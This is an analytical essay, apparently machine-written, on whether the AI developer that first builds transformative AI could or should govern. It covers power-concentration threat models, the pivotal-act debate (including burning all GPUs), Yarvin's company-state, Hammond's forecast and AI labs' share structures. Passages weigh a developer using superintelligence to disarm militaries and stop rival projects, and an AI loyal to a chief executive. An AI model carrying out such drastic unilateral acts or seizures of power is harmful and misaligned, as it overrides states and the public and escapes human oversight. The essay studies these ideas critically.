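# Could the organisation that first builds transformative AI govern what follows?

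## What it would mean for an AI developer to govern

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, are trying to build AI that does nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people do. If one of them succeeded well before the others, it might gain power over politics, the economy and the rules for AI. A developer here means the organisation, usually a company, that builds and controls the most capable AI systems. Whether a developer could govern depends partly on AI and partly on old questions about rulers, namely whether it could keep power, whether it could run things, and whether anybody would have good reason to accept its rule.

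People in the industry now argue publicly about a version of this. In November, Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that executives at rival companies were attacking a view said to be common inside Anthropic, that humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied the same day that he wants this.

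Handing decisions to an AI system is close to handing them to the company that made it, because somebody has to choose the system's values and instructions. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a work-in-progress note from the research group Forethought, observes that the obvious choice is the governing board of the project that builds the system. The board would then rule through the system if the training works, but if it fails, the system may rule independently, which is a separate and arguably worse problem.

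### The terms

Transformative AI is AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did, or more. The term comes from the funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser complains that most people who encounter the term imagine something much too small, because they have heard talk of a "fourth industrial revolution". To show the scale he meant, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. His charts show far larger changes after the industrial revolution than around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

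That definition does not specify what the AI can do. *Transformative AI*, an AI Alignment Forum entry by plex, Yaakov T and Worley, notes that the term refers to effects on the world, whereas "artificial general intelligence" and "superintelligence" refer to capabilities.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work, but there is no agreed test for it. OpenAI's mission statement, as the host read it out before Shavit's talk *Practices for Governing Agentic Systems* (2024), describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, mentions two definitions based on economic measures, $100 billion in profits and world economic growth of 10 per cent. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) uses the term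 "Expert AGI" for a system that does at least as well as nine in ten skilled adults on many kinds of mental work. This definition is probably the most useful for the question of governing, because much of what a government does is office work by skilled adults.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best people at nearly all intellectual work. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote in November 2026 that it "is arriving", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. He seems to have been reacting to an Anthropic mathematician's claim to have found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with the company's Claude model, though nobody had yet verified the proof.

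An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that capabilities rise very fast, because better systems do better research, which yields better systems. *Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) explains that this bears on power because the same lead in time becomes a larger lead in capability when progress speeds up. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another for about two years, which is not much of a lead at today's pace. To illustrate with invented numbers, a company three months ahead leads by about 19 per cent if capability on some scale doubles every year, and by a factor of eight if it doubles every month.

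The most extreme case is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate every other actor, including states. AGI need not produce one. Forethought's list of possible outcomes of building AGI includes one in which not much happens: progress hits bottlenecks, competitors soon catch up and existing governments cope. A developer could also govern a good deal without dominating the world. A company that runs a country's tax office and controls the software in that country's drones is already doing some governing, regardless of what its rivals abroad do.

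### Power, competence and legitimacy

An organisation can have the ability to hold power against rivals, administer competently, or win acceptance as a legitimate authority without having the other two. People who talk about a developer "taking over" tend to treat these three abilities as one.

Suppose a developer, Corrin, operates in a country of ten million people. Its systems have broken into the army's communications and every competitor's servers, and nobody can dislodge it. Corrin decrees a land tax, but its land register is twenty years out of date, half the bills go to dead people, and villagers pay only when a drone is overhead. Corrin has power, but it lacks the accurate records and routine compliance it needs to govern.

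Suppose instead that the finance ministry hires Corrin to run pensions. Corrin is an excellent administrator. It pays pensioners on time, and anyone who disputes a payment gets a sensible answer the same day. But it is still a contractor. The ministry can drop it at a month's notice, and pensioners see it as no more of an authority over them than the firm that prints the banknotes.

Or suppose that the banks fail, and voters in a fair referendum put Corrin in charge of rebuilding them for two years. Corrin has a strong mandate, but its systems lose track of a third of the deposits, and the largest bank, which has a stronger AI from another developer, refuses to show Corrin its accounts.

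"Legitimacy" can mean that people accept an authority or that they would be justified in accepting it. Acceptance is usually at least some evidence of justification, but it might be poor evidence when the authority is an AI developer. Cotra raises the possibility of AI that writes propaganda able to persuade people of virtually anything. People who had been reading such propaganda might warmly accept the developer's rule without having been given a good reason to.

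People still disagree about whether competence can give a ruler legitimacy. According to Mills, Amodei and others reason that once AI has clearly outdone every human at curing disease or averting disasters, it would be irrational, and perhaps wrong, for people to keep control. Supporters of this view argue that, similarly, people should drive much less once statistics show that self-driving cars are safer drivers. Amodei rejects the political conclusion. According to *A IA pode ficar mais inteligente que os humanos* (2026), in the Brazilian business magazine Exame, he wrote that even the promise of safer or more efficient decisions does not justify giving up democratic legitimacy or people's autonomy.

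The car comparison is weaker than it appears. Everyone in a car agrees on the destination and wants to arrive uninjured, so a count of crashes can settle who should drive. No such count exists for how much to tax inheritance or whom to let into the country, because people disagree about the goals themselves, and a more capable government doesn't resolve that disagreement.

### Politics and administration

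Political science has long distinguished deciding what a government should do (politics) from carrying it out (administration). In *The Study of Administration* (1887), Woodrow Wilson, then a scholar and later president of the United States, complained that for some twenty-two centuries writers on politics had argued about who should make the law and what it should be, and had left clerks to arrange how it was carried out. He wanted a science of that work, which he called public administration and defined as the "detailed and systematic execution of public law". A legislature's decision to levy a tax is politics, while assessing and collecting the tax is administration, as are delivering the mail, recruiting the army and hanging a criminal. Wilson thought administrators should have a good deal of freedom in choosing how to carry out the tasks they were given.

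Wilson thought the best administration of his day had originated under absolute rulers, in Prussia and in Napoleon's France, because one ruler could adopt a simple plan and impose it. A democracy has to persuade millions of people first, and gets a compromise. The monarchies of continental Europe, he wrote, also used good administration to put off giving up power, by making themselves "too efficient to be dispensed with, too smoothly operative to be noticed". He still preferred the English and American course, writing that administration resting on illiberal principles, however perfect, gives people only "a poor counterfeit of liberty". An AI developer, with one chain of command and very capable systems, might well administer better than an elected government. On Wilson's view, that would give it no greater right to make law.

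Bullock and colleagues apply the distinction to AGI. They say politics concerns who decides, who makes the rules, and how those people come to hold their positions. Administration concerns choices, actions and institutions, or the "how" of government rather than the "what". Much of their paper considers governments that adopt AGI for their own offices. They fear two outcomes, which they describe using terms from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. In a "despotic Leviathan", AGI makes the state too strong for society to restrain. In an "absent Leviathan", the state loses capacity and legitimacy to private actors who have AGI. A developer that governed would be an extreme case of the absent Leviathan, but might quickly come to resemble the despotic one.

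Amodei makes nearly the same distinction as Wilson in replying to his critics. Exame reports that he separates automating tasks, such as driving a car or writing a program from start to finish, from transferring authority over society.

Scholars have argued ever since about how well the line holds, and *Classical Formulations*, a study of the debate held at Leiden University, places Wilson's essay among the classics that they keep reinterpreting. Wilson admitted that nobody could draw the line neatly between one government department and another. Bullock and colleagues call the two sides "indistinct", and one of their examples shows why. In 2022 the American road-safety regulator had Tesla recall a version of its driving software because the cars rolled slowly through stop signs at empty junctions. The software had learned this from human drivers, who often do the same. The law forbids it,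 but traffic officers use their discretion. Once software made every rolling stop visible to the regulator, a habit that everyone had tolerated was treated as a violation, even though no legislature had voted for a stricter rule.

A developer that promised only to administer would still make thousands of choices of this kind. It might also become more involved in politics, since Bullock and colleagues expect that an AGI system could draft policy proposals, rank them and collect the public's reactions, which amounts to setting a parliament's agenda.

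Much therefore depends on whether anyone can dismiss the administrator. "There is no danger in power, if only it be not irresponsible," Wilson wrote, referring to officials whom the public could identify and call to account. Corrin's pension contract meets that condition when it is signed. Ten years later, the ministry may have no staff who know how to pay pensions, and the month's notice would then offer little protection. The administrator would have gained power through its competence, without a coup or even a change in the contract. Cotra raises the same worry about police and armies that depend wholly on one company's AI, where the stakes are higher.

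### Political, economic and regulatory arrangements

In August 2026 OpenAI's new Strategic Futures team opened a blog by asking how to restructure free society to preserve individual rights and agency. The opening post, *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026), gives its author's views, not the company's. "Restructure" could mean at least three things, and a developer might gain control of one but not the others.

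Political arrangements determine who makes law and who commands force. Cotra warns that police and soldiers could come to depend on an AI whose makers have trained it to obey the chief executive instead of the ordinary chain of command.

Economic arrangements determine who owns, who taxes and who distributes. Kim's newspaper column *Why we need a TVA for AI* mentions proposals for taxes on robots and for publicly held shares that would pass AI companies' profits on to citizens but give them no vote. Kim cites a dam on the Tennessee River as a precedent. In 1921 Henry Ford offered to lease the dam from the American government and buy the government's factories there. He promised a million jobs and the public was enthusiastic, but Congress refused, and a public body, the Tennessee Valley Authority, later extended public control over the region's power. Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving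 Grace*, which Mills quotes, raises the more exotic possibility of an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think it makes sense to reward in people, perhaps on principles taken from human values.

Regulatory arrangements settle who decides which AI anyone may build and use. Kim's column also mentions "golden shares", which would let a government veto a company's decisions when public safety is at stake. Two of OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki, have called for an international body that could slow work on the most advanced systems if necessary, as The Decoder reports in *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*. Critics reply that the companies have already made the most important decision, which is whether to build the technology at all. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* cites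 an exercise in which Anthropic and a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, asked around 1,000 Americans to help revise the principles that guide Claude. Anthropic did not ask them that question, and it kept control over what to do with their answers. The objection has force even against a well-intentioned developer, because it concerns who made the decision rather than whether they decided well.

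The three kinds of arrangement soon overlap under pressure. A developer might want only to stop others from building dangerous AI, and be content to leave taxes, courts and elections alone. But if a country refuses to let inspectors into its data centres, the developer can either give up or use force, directly or through a state. If it uses force, it is exercising political power in the fullest sense. Economic power looks easier to hold by itself, at least for a while, because a company could do most of a country's work under laws it had no part in writing.

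There are four views on what would or should happen if a developer gained a commanding lead. The first is that the developer would in practice become the government, and would be able to govern. The second is that a company is the wrong kind of body to govern people. The third is that governments would take control of the developer before it could govern. The fourth is that whoever leads should be allowed to hold power for a short, fixed period and then hand it over. The evidence comes from revolutionaries who won and then had to run a country, chartered companies that taxed and policed territory, research on AI systems that do administrative work, and what AI developers have done with the power they already have.

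## The case that the first developer would govern, and could

Few AI developers say they want to govern anyone, and Amodei has publicly rejected the idea. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch wrote that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not seem to hold even the narrower view that the first company with AGI should forcibly shut down the others. So the case that a developer would govern comes mostly from outside the companies, and most of it doesn't require them to be ambitious. One argument is that a large enough lead would make a developer the government whether or not it had planned to be. Another is that a responsible developer would have to use its lead against everyone else, since otherwise somebody would soon build an AI that kills everyone. A third argument, older than OpenAI, is that companies govern better than states.

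### Power by default

Forethought's argument about power starts from the assumption that developers can solve alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. The project that first builds AGI must then write down what the system is to obey, in a document that developers call a constitution or model specification. No document covers every case, and somebody has to be able to amend it, so the project's board is likely to have the final say. The board would then also control the later systems that the AGI builds.

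The next step is an intelligence explosion, which gives the project superintelligence while everyone else is well behind. Forethought thinks the project might then be able to automate more than 99 per cent of the economy, raise an army very quickly, disarm other militaries without bloodshed, and stop anyone else from building superintelligence. It admits the list is speculative. But a project that could do even half of these things would have a decisive strategic advantage, unless other actors restrained it quickly.

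From then on, what happens to the world depends on what the project decides. It might publish its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, so that anybody could run the system, or it might give them to political leaders. But giving power away would be the project's own choice, and in that sense the project would already be a de facto world government.

How likely this is depends on how fast AI progress becomes, how long it stays fast, and how far the project can manage without outsiders. Speed matters for the reason Cotra gives. Duration matters because a longer period of fast progress gives the leader more time to use its lead and much more capability to use. In the earlier example, a company is three months ahead while capability doubles every month. If the doubling stops after three months, the company's eightfold lead is brief, because its rival makes the same progress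 over the next three months and catches up. If the doubling lasts a year, the company stays eight times ahead for nine months and ends the year about 4,000 times as capable as it began.

Concentration matters because a project that needs new chips, more electricity or another company's data centres at every stage depends on suppliers who can refuse or ask for a share of control in return. If the project can reach superintelligence with the computers it already has, it doesn't need their agreement.

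Nobody knows how fast, long or concentrated an intelligence explosion would be. Forethought considers some kind of intelligence explosion fairly likely, but claims only that we can't rule out a very fast, long and concentrated one. That is reason enough to plan for the possibility, as its note intends, but it doesn't show that the first developer will probably rule the world.

Forethought also thinks a private company is the least likely kind of project to get this far. Its home government starts with far more force, can monitor the company, and can take it over. A government project wouldn't have that problem, though other countries might threaten war or withhold parts for making chips until it shared the weights. A coalition of governments would be even harder to stop, because it would have more force and might include the whole chip supply chain. Forethought would prefer a coalition anyway,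 partly because company boards weren't designed to hold political power. It would want the coalition to govern only for a fixed term.

If the first developer is a company, the argument depends most on nobody stopping it after it starts to look dangerous and before it becomes unstoppable. A slow intelligence explosion would make that period long, giving a government that understands what is happening time to act.

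Even if nobody stopped the company, this would show only that it had power, not that it could govern. Corrin, the imaginary developer that controls an army's communications but sends tax bills to dead people, has power too. Forethought seems to assume that superintelligence would supply whatever else a government needs. A superintelligence could presumably compile a land register quickly, but it is less obvious that it could make ten million people willing to pay the tax.

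### The pivotal act

Forethought's project could end up ruling the world more or less by accident. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the danger that AI might kill everyone, thinks the first developer to build AGI safely would have to deliberately take some drastic action.

Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that the world can't simply decide not to build AGI, because GPUs, the chips that run AI, are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. He expects that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. If all the powerful developers held back, weaker ones would still reach that point later. Building a weak, harmless AI wouldn't help either. He compares it to building a sponge, which is harmless but doesn't stop Facebook's AI lab from destroying the world six months later. He concludes that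 the leader must use its AI for a single large task that stops everyone else from building a dangerous one, which he calls a pivotal act.

His usual example is burning all the GPUs in the world. He says he doesn't advocate this, but every pivotal act he knows of is too far outside respectable opinion to propose, so he uses it as a stand-in to indicate roughly how powerful the AI would have to be. He also thinks there is no gentle version, because no act is weak enough to be safe whatever the AI wanted, strong enough to stop every other project, and yet impossible for people to carry out today without AI.

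Yudkowsky's claim is about what a developer would have to do if it built an AI that could carry out such a task without killing everyone. He thinks developers are not on course to build one.

A commenter on Critch's essay argued that a developer that burned the GPUs would end up having to govern. Every government would then regard the developer as an enemy, and countries would rebuild their chip factories. The developer would therefore need to be able to defeat every army, and then to persuade the world's governments or replace them. The commenter thought that any real pivotal act would turn the developer into "an AGI-powered world government". Someone replied, without claiming that either idea was realistic, that AI-written propaganda might avoid a fight with governments, or that tiny machines could keep destroying GPUs and do little else. The first commenter answered that ruling by propaganda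 is still ruling, and that people would design chips that the machines didn't recognise.

The first commenter seems to be right. A developer can destroy something once by attacking it, but to keep it from coming back, the developer needs inspectors, penalties and someone to decide doubtful cases, which are most of what a government has.

Critch agrees with Yudkowsky that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if other projects keep running, one of them will probably build the AI that does it. But he denies that the first developer should therefore attack the others, mainly because planning an attack would lead rivals to hurry to build AGI first and take more risks in doing so. The planning would take years, and employees leave and talk. Once rivals learned that the company was willing to break into their data centres, they would fear for their property and perhaps their lives.

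The plan would also damage the company from inside. It would have to hire people willing to sabotage others for the greater good, who might not trust one another for long. Critch adds in *Pivotal Outcomes and Pivotal Processes* (2022) that a chief executive would have to wonder whether one of them might slip out with a thumb drive and use the AI against the company. If the company got AGI first, its staff would feel pressure to use it at once, before competitors could shut them down.

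Critch proposes an alternative, which he calls a pivotal process. He thinks a leading company will probably have other surprising capabilities before it has AGI, and can show them to influential outsiders who had not believed in the danger. Those outsiders can then help to regulate. He accepts that humanity might need ways to destroy hardware in an emergency, such as devices that disable computers with an electromagnetic pulse, but he doesn't want AGI companies to plan them. Several states and companies could share the work, with some designing the devices and others installing them in their own territory. He claims only that this process is safer and more practical than a single act, not that it will succeed.

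Yudkowsky replied by asking who would run the devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He thought Critch's proposal sounded less frightening than burning GPUs only because it was vaguer, and that it concealed a world dictatorship. He has a point about enforcement, since a process that worked would need many of the same inspectors. But if the inspectors answer to several states, one state can object when another misuses them, whereas nobody outside the company can object if they all answer to one company.

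Another defender of pivotal acts, whom Critch addresses as John, pointed to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them. Governments had not banned it even though people know what a plague looks like, so he doubted that a demonstration of AI would persuade them. John granted that planning a pivotal act has downsides, but he thought it was several orders of magnitude more likely to work than an agreement among governments. About a year later he conceded that events had gone somewhat against him. Governments had moved marginally closer to banning AI research, though they had not banned it and he didn't expect them to.

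Others doubted that the intention would make much difference, because companies already have more than enough reasons to race. One defender, in the comments on Critch's second essay, objected mainly to making the subject taboo. They argued that if a pivotal act proves necessary, it would be better to have discussed it for years than to improvise one at the last minute. As a less destructive act, the same commenter suggested using AGI to run thousands of fast copies of the best human thinkers, who could monitor AI projects worldwide and intervene before anything dangerous happened. An opponent in the thread put the chance that a planned pivotal act is the solution at perhaps 2 to 5 per cent, and favoured many small changes that add up.

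The dispute resumed in 2026, when an anonymous essay, *The Possessed Machines*, compared pivotal acts to a theory in Dostoevsky's novel *Demons* that begins with freedom and ends with despotism. *Problems with "The Possessed Machines"* replied that a monstrous conclusion doesn't refute an argument, and that a critic has to find the false premise. A reader of that reply disagreed, arguing that an intolerable conclusion lets one infer that the argument contains an error before finding it.

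This case needs to defend the premise that only the leading developer could stop the other projects in time. One commenter on another copy of Critch's first essay said the biggest crux was pessimism about persuading institutions such as the United Nations. If governments can act together to stop the projects, no company needs to do it. Another commenter asked why the other projects would be so deadly, since a leader with a safe AI could develop vaccines against engineered viruses and threaten to shut down any AI that attacked people. Critch and Yudkowsky both assume that such defences would fail, but if they are wrong, the leader could let its rivals continue.

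### A state run as a company

A developer that took power for good reasons might still govern badly. But Curtis Yarvin, an American programmer and blogger, has argued since 2007 that companies would be good at governing, though he was writing about companies in general rather than AI developers.

Yarvin gives the basic design in *Against Political Freedom* (2007), on his blog Unqualified Reservations. He writes that a state is "a business which owns a country". Its owners hold tradable shares, each carrying one vote and a fixed fraction of the profit. The shareholders elect a board, which hires and fires the managers. Residents are customers and don't vote. He calls this neocameralism and developed it further under the pen name Mencius Moldbug in a series of posts that became the book *Patchwork* (2008).

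In a passage that the Seasteading Institute quotes, Yarvin says that such a state operates "for the exclusive benefit of its shareholders". Residents are supposed to do well because treating them well is profitable. For example, he argues, people like living under a government they can trust, so a state that wants profit will work hard to keep its promises even though no higher authority makes it do so. By the same reasoning, jailing critics would be a commercial mistake, at least if it drove away skilled people who pay rent and taxes.

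Yarvin thinks that the purpose of property is to prevent violence, so he judges a property right by whether it is stable. In a passage quoted by Econlib, he says that someone who shares his view is "completely unconcerned with the moral legitimacy of property rights". He regards the United States government as a corporation that already owns its part of North America. On this view, people should ask whether anyone would be likely to dislodge an AI developer that ruled, rather than whether it had any right to rule.

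In a newspaper interview quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Democracy, Capitalism and Monarchy (Yarvin)* (2025), Yarvin argues that monarchies are competent. He asks people to look around a room and point out everything in it that a monarchy made. He counts companies as "little monarchies", so his examples include a laptop.

Marginal Revolution calls this kind of thinking superficial, and Econlib (2008) had explained the problem long before. Companies run tolerably well because competition drives the worst ones out of business, not because they are efficient by nature. A laptop is good because people could have bought a different one. A company with the American government's monopoly would lose the pressure that made it good.

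This seems to be the most important objection to Yarvin, because his whole scheme depends on residents being able to leave for somewhere better. *Reading Moldbug* (2015) notes that he mentions the possibility that a sovereign company might stop people from emigrating, but could have said more about it. The same post describes his suggestion that the project could start with private cities, which would help because moving to the next city is easier than moving to another continent.

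Yarvin's argument is hard to combine with Forethought's. A developer with a decisive strategic advantage would have no competitors, and people who disliked its rule would have nowhere else to go. So the more convincing the argument that it would hold power, the less reason there is to expect it to govern like a company that might lose its customers.

The shareholders also need a way to dismiss a manager who commands an army. A sympathetic blogger argues in *Checked Power* (2016) that the scheme "absolutely requires" cryptographic locks on weapons, so that shareholders can enforce their votes. Compact's *The Fantasy of the CEO Monarch* objects that a chief executive whom a board can remove isn't a monarch, and that electing a new board every year would bring back the gridlock Yarvin wants to escape. The first objection is true but does little to weaken the early design, in which the board's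 purpose was to remove a bad ruler. The second is doubtful, since many ordinary companies elect directors annually without changing course each time.

It counts more against Yarvin's later writing. Astral Codex Ten's *Moldbug Sold Out* accuses him of using the careful early design to make autocracy look respectable while supporting a politician who has adopted none of it. The Bulwark's *Curtis Yarvin's Cranky Yearnings* describes a story he published in 2021, in which the people overthrow a bad government and a visionary from the private sector becomes the new monarch. Without the board and the locks, the only evidence that this monarch would govern well is that he used to run a company.

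### Governments that fall behind

A company could also take over much of the work of governing just by being better than the state people actually have, even if it were no better than a good state. In the third part of *AI and Leviathan* (2023), Samuel Hammond, who also co-wrote the paper on AGI and the two Leviathans, describes how this might happen.

Hammond starts with transaction costs, the time and money people spend finding one another, agreeing on terms, and checking that the other side keeps to them. Governments do some of this work because it was once too expensive for anyone else. Cities used to license taxis, for example, partly because a passenger had no way to check on a driver. Then apps such as Uber let passengers rate drivers and follow the route, and taxis' share of trips in New York fell from about 90 per cent to about 10 per cent in five years. Competing companies came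 to set most of the rules that a public commission had set. Hammond expects AI to lower the same costs across much of the economy.

He also thinks people accept more control from private organisations than from governments. They let airports search them and comedy clubs take their phones, because they chose to go there and can leave. Companies don't have to respect people's rights the way governments do, and they can exclude anyone who won't accept their terms. This lets them use technology that governments couldn't easily use.

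His forecast runs from 2024 to the 2040s. By the early 2030s, American agencies can no longer keep track of the economy. Tax audits collapse, because income shifts from wages to capital and AI accountants make everyone's affairs more complicated. AI-assisted lawsuits swamp the courts, so people take their disputes to private AI judges that can read all the evidence and decide in an afternoon. Shoppers trust AI certification of food and products more than federal inspection. Later in the decade, neighbourhoods buy their own drones and cameras, and the federal government hands more and more of its work to contractors. After 2040, the companies that own computing infrastructure decide which AI systems anyone may run, and cities turn themselves into company towns that pay for security out of land rents.

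In Wilson's terms, most of this is administration, and it passes to companies without a coup or an intelligence explosion. Some of it goes further, since deciding which AI people may run is a large political power. But Hammond imagines many competing providers, not one company. Yarvin also needs this competition, while Forethought's scenario removes it. Hammond also assumes that shortages of data and computing power keep AGI from leading straight to superintelligence. To govern in his world, one developer would have to own something that all the other providers relied on, such as the model behind the judges, the inspectors and the drones.

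The services might be excellent for the people who can buy them, but Hammond expects roving militias and drug cartels outside the secure cities. He says America would be a failed state if it weren't for its scattered well-run districts. A country can have good private services and still have no one whose job is to look after the rest of it.

As Hammond says, all of this depends on the American government changing little or not at all. In the same forecast, countries whose citizens trust their officials reform their civil services thoroughly, and some remain open societies with strong digital governments like Estonia's. Hammond doesn't want the American outcome. His story ends in about 2045, when engineers in a privately run city in California are about to switch on a superintelligence they have trained. They know the danger, and no government is able to stop them any longer.

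## The case that a company is unfit to govern

The engineers in Hammond's story work for a private city, and nobody outside it has any say in whether they switch on their superintelligence. Many people would object to that even if they trusted the engineers. Part of the objection is about structure, because the rules companies have for controlling their managers weren't written for managers with political power. The rest is about legitimacy, because the people a developer would govern never agreed to it. A developer can improve its structure by rewriting its charter, but it would still lack those people's consent.

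### Who can remove whom

Forethought argues that nobody has designed or tested corporate governance for political power. Its usual purpose is to stop managers from wasting investors' money. Shareholders elect directors, who hire and fire the chief executive. Shareholders who are still unhappy can sell their shares or go to court.

The checks on a company's leaders depend on a state above the company. If a dismissed chief executive refused to leave, a judge would order him out and the police would eventually remove him, but if the company had become the government, the police would work for him. A governing company would also have a conflict of interest, as the East India Company had in Bengal, because it would tax the people it governed and pay the proceeds to its shareholders.

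Anthropic and OpenAI have both departed from the usual design, and Anthropic's version is more elaborate. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public in November, sets out five classes of shares.

| Class | Main holder | Votes | Economic rights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
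| F | The seven founders, through a company they own | 50.1 per cent on general matters, including the election of the other directors | No |
| A | Ordinary investors | One vote per share | Yes |
| N | Business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The trust is the most unusual part of Anthropic's structure. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with experience in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and with no financial interest in the company. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the pseudonymous blogger loops, explains that they serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. When loops wrote in October, the agreement that governs the trust was not public, so outsiders couldn't check who might be able to dissolve the trust or whether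 it had promised to appoint particular people.

The trust can't dismiss Dario Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit notes in *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. It would have to elect directors willing to do so, and they would need a majority. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the trust fills four of the seven board seats. But according to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, it fills only three of them freely. The seventh director could break a tie, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. Head Topics is a news aggregator and other accounts omit this condition, so its report may be wrong. If the report is right, the trust can't assemble a majority against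 the founders' wishes.

The founders clearly have influence on that committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, has a seat on it. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors on such committees, but it exempts companies that a single holder controls, and Anthropic is one of them because of the trust's power over its board.

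The founders decide by majority vote how to use their special share, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. All the Class A shareholders together have 49.9 per cent of the votes, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so four founders can outvote every other shareholder on general matters. Once most of the founders have gone and their special share has lapsed, the directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which will make replacing the whole board slow.

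A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI. Since a restructuring in October 2025, it has had the power to appoint and remove the directors of the company that builds the models, although it emerged with only about a quarter of the shares. Google DeepMind belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, and has no outside shareholders of its own. Anybody can buy Alphabet shares, but a small group holds the controlling stake, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom noted in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, own shares that carry ten votes each, and together they have had slightly more than half of the votes.

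About a dozen people at Anthropic, one nonprofit board at OpenAI and two men at Alphabet hold the deciding votes, and the public chooses none of them.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors are legally required to balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. But Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, lets only shareholders with a large enough holding sue to enforce that duty, so someone who loses a job or a pension because of Claude can't. Sarah Kreps, a Cornell professor quoted by Head Topics, expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes expensive.

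These structures would probably do some good if the main danger were investors who wanted to sell an unsafe product, but less if it were the founders, because each protection against investors removes someone who could have stopped the founders. At Anthropic, the trust is the main check on the founders that remains.

### Whom the AI would obey

A chief executive today depends on thousands of employees, who can refuse an order, resign or talk to a journalist. Once AI does most of the company's work, it matters much more whose orders the AI follows. Forethought expects a company's AGI to be loyal either to the chief executive or to the company's system of governance, and considers both outcomes bad.

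If the AGI obeys the chief executive, and the company has become a de facto world government, then the chief executive is probably an autocrat, because nobody else needs to agree to their decisions.

If the AI obeys the company's procedures, it acts on whatever the board and shareholders have properly decided. Forethought still sees a major risk of dictatorship, because the chief executive might outwit the directors, make a deal with them and the largest shareholders, or start ignoring them. If none of this happens, the largest shareholders rule, and they are probably a small fraction of society.

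The chief executive might outwit the board. Suppose Corrin's AI obeys any valid vote of the company's seven directors. The chief executive briefs them once a month, with the AI's help, and one month he asks for permanent command of the country's drones, for use in emergencies. The directors, who have read only his briefing, agree by six votes to one. The AI confirms that the votes are genuine and hands over the drones. Everyone has followed the procedure, but the procedure doesn't require the directors to understand what they are giving up.

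A chief executive would find it harder to ignore the board if the AI were really loyal to the board, because it would refuse to help. The chief executive would need a way to retrain it, or a second copy without that loyalty. A company that wanted to keep its chief executive in check would therefore have to watch the people with access to training and model weights at least as closely as it watched the voting.

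The claim about large shareholders describes Alphabet well, since its two founders are also its largest voters, but it fits Anthropic less well. Amazon and Google each hold a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, according to The Tech Portal, but neither can outvote the founders or the trust. An AI loyal to Anthropic's procedures would in effect answer to seven founders and five trustees, an even smaller fraction of society than Anthropic's shareholders. The trustees have no money at stake, which should make them more willing to accept a loss for the public's sake. The founders each own about 240 million ordinary shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price, though they have promised to give away 80 per cent of their wealth.

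A developer might try to escape the dilemma by training its AI to refuse to help anybody seize power, including the developer. This would protect against a takeover for as long as the training lasted. But the AI's rules will contain mistakes, and somebody has to be able to correct them. If the chief executive or the board can do that alone, the dilemma returns. If a court or a government has to agree, the company no longer governs by itself, which is roughly what the critics want.

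### Wider ownership

If too few people control the company, one remedy is to let more people buy shares in it. Bostrom proposes "open global investment", in which companies build AGI under government regulation and people all over the world own shares in them. He thinks the current situation already resembles this model, and that governments should move closer to it instead of nationalising AI.

In one version he describes, a single American company, "AGI Corp", sells shares to private investors, pension funds and foreign governments, including America's rivals, perhaps with a limit of 20 per cent for any one country. Some shares carry one vote, some ten and some a thousand. The company might sell the shares with more votes only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. The American government can ban an unsafe product or halt development. In return, it promises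 not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or make foreigners sell their shares.

Governments break promises, so Bostrom suggests ways to deter a government from breaking this one. The company could put data centres in several countries. It could also build computers that run only while enough foreign governments keep sending coded messages. If nine governments held keys and the computers needed messages from four, any six could shut the computers down by staying silent.

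Bostrom relies on property law because it is old and well tested, unlike any institution invented for AGI. Rich and powerful shareholders would have a personal reason to defend the arrangement, and a rival country could buy a share of the profits instead of racing or resorting to sabotage.

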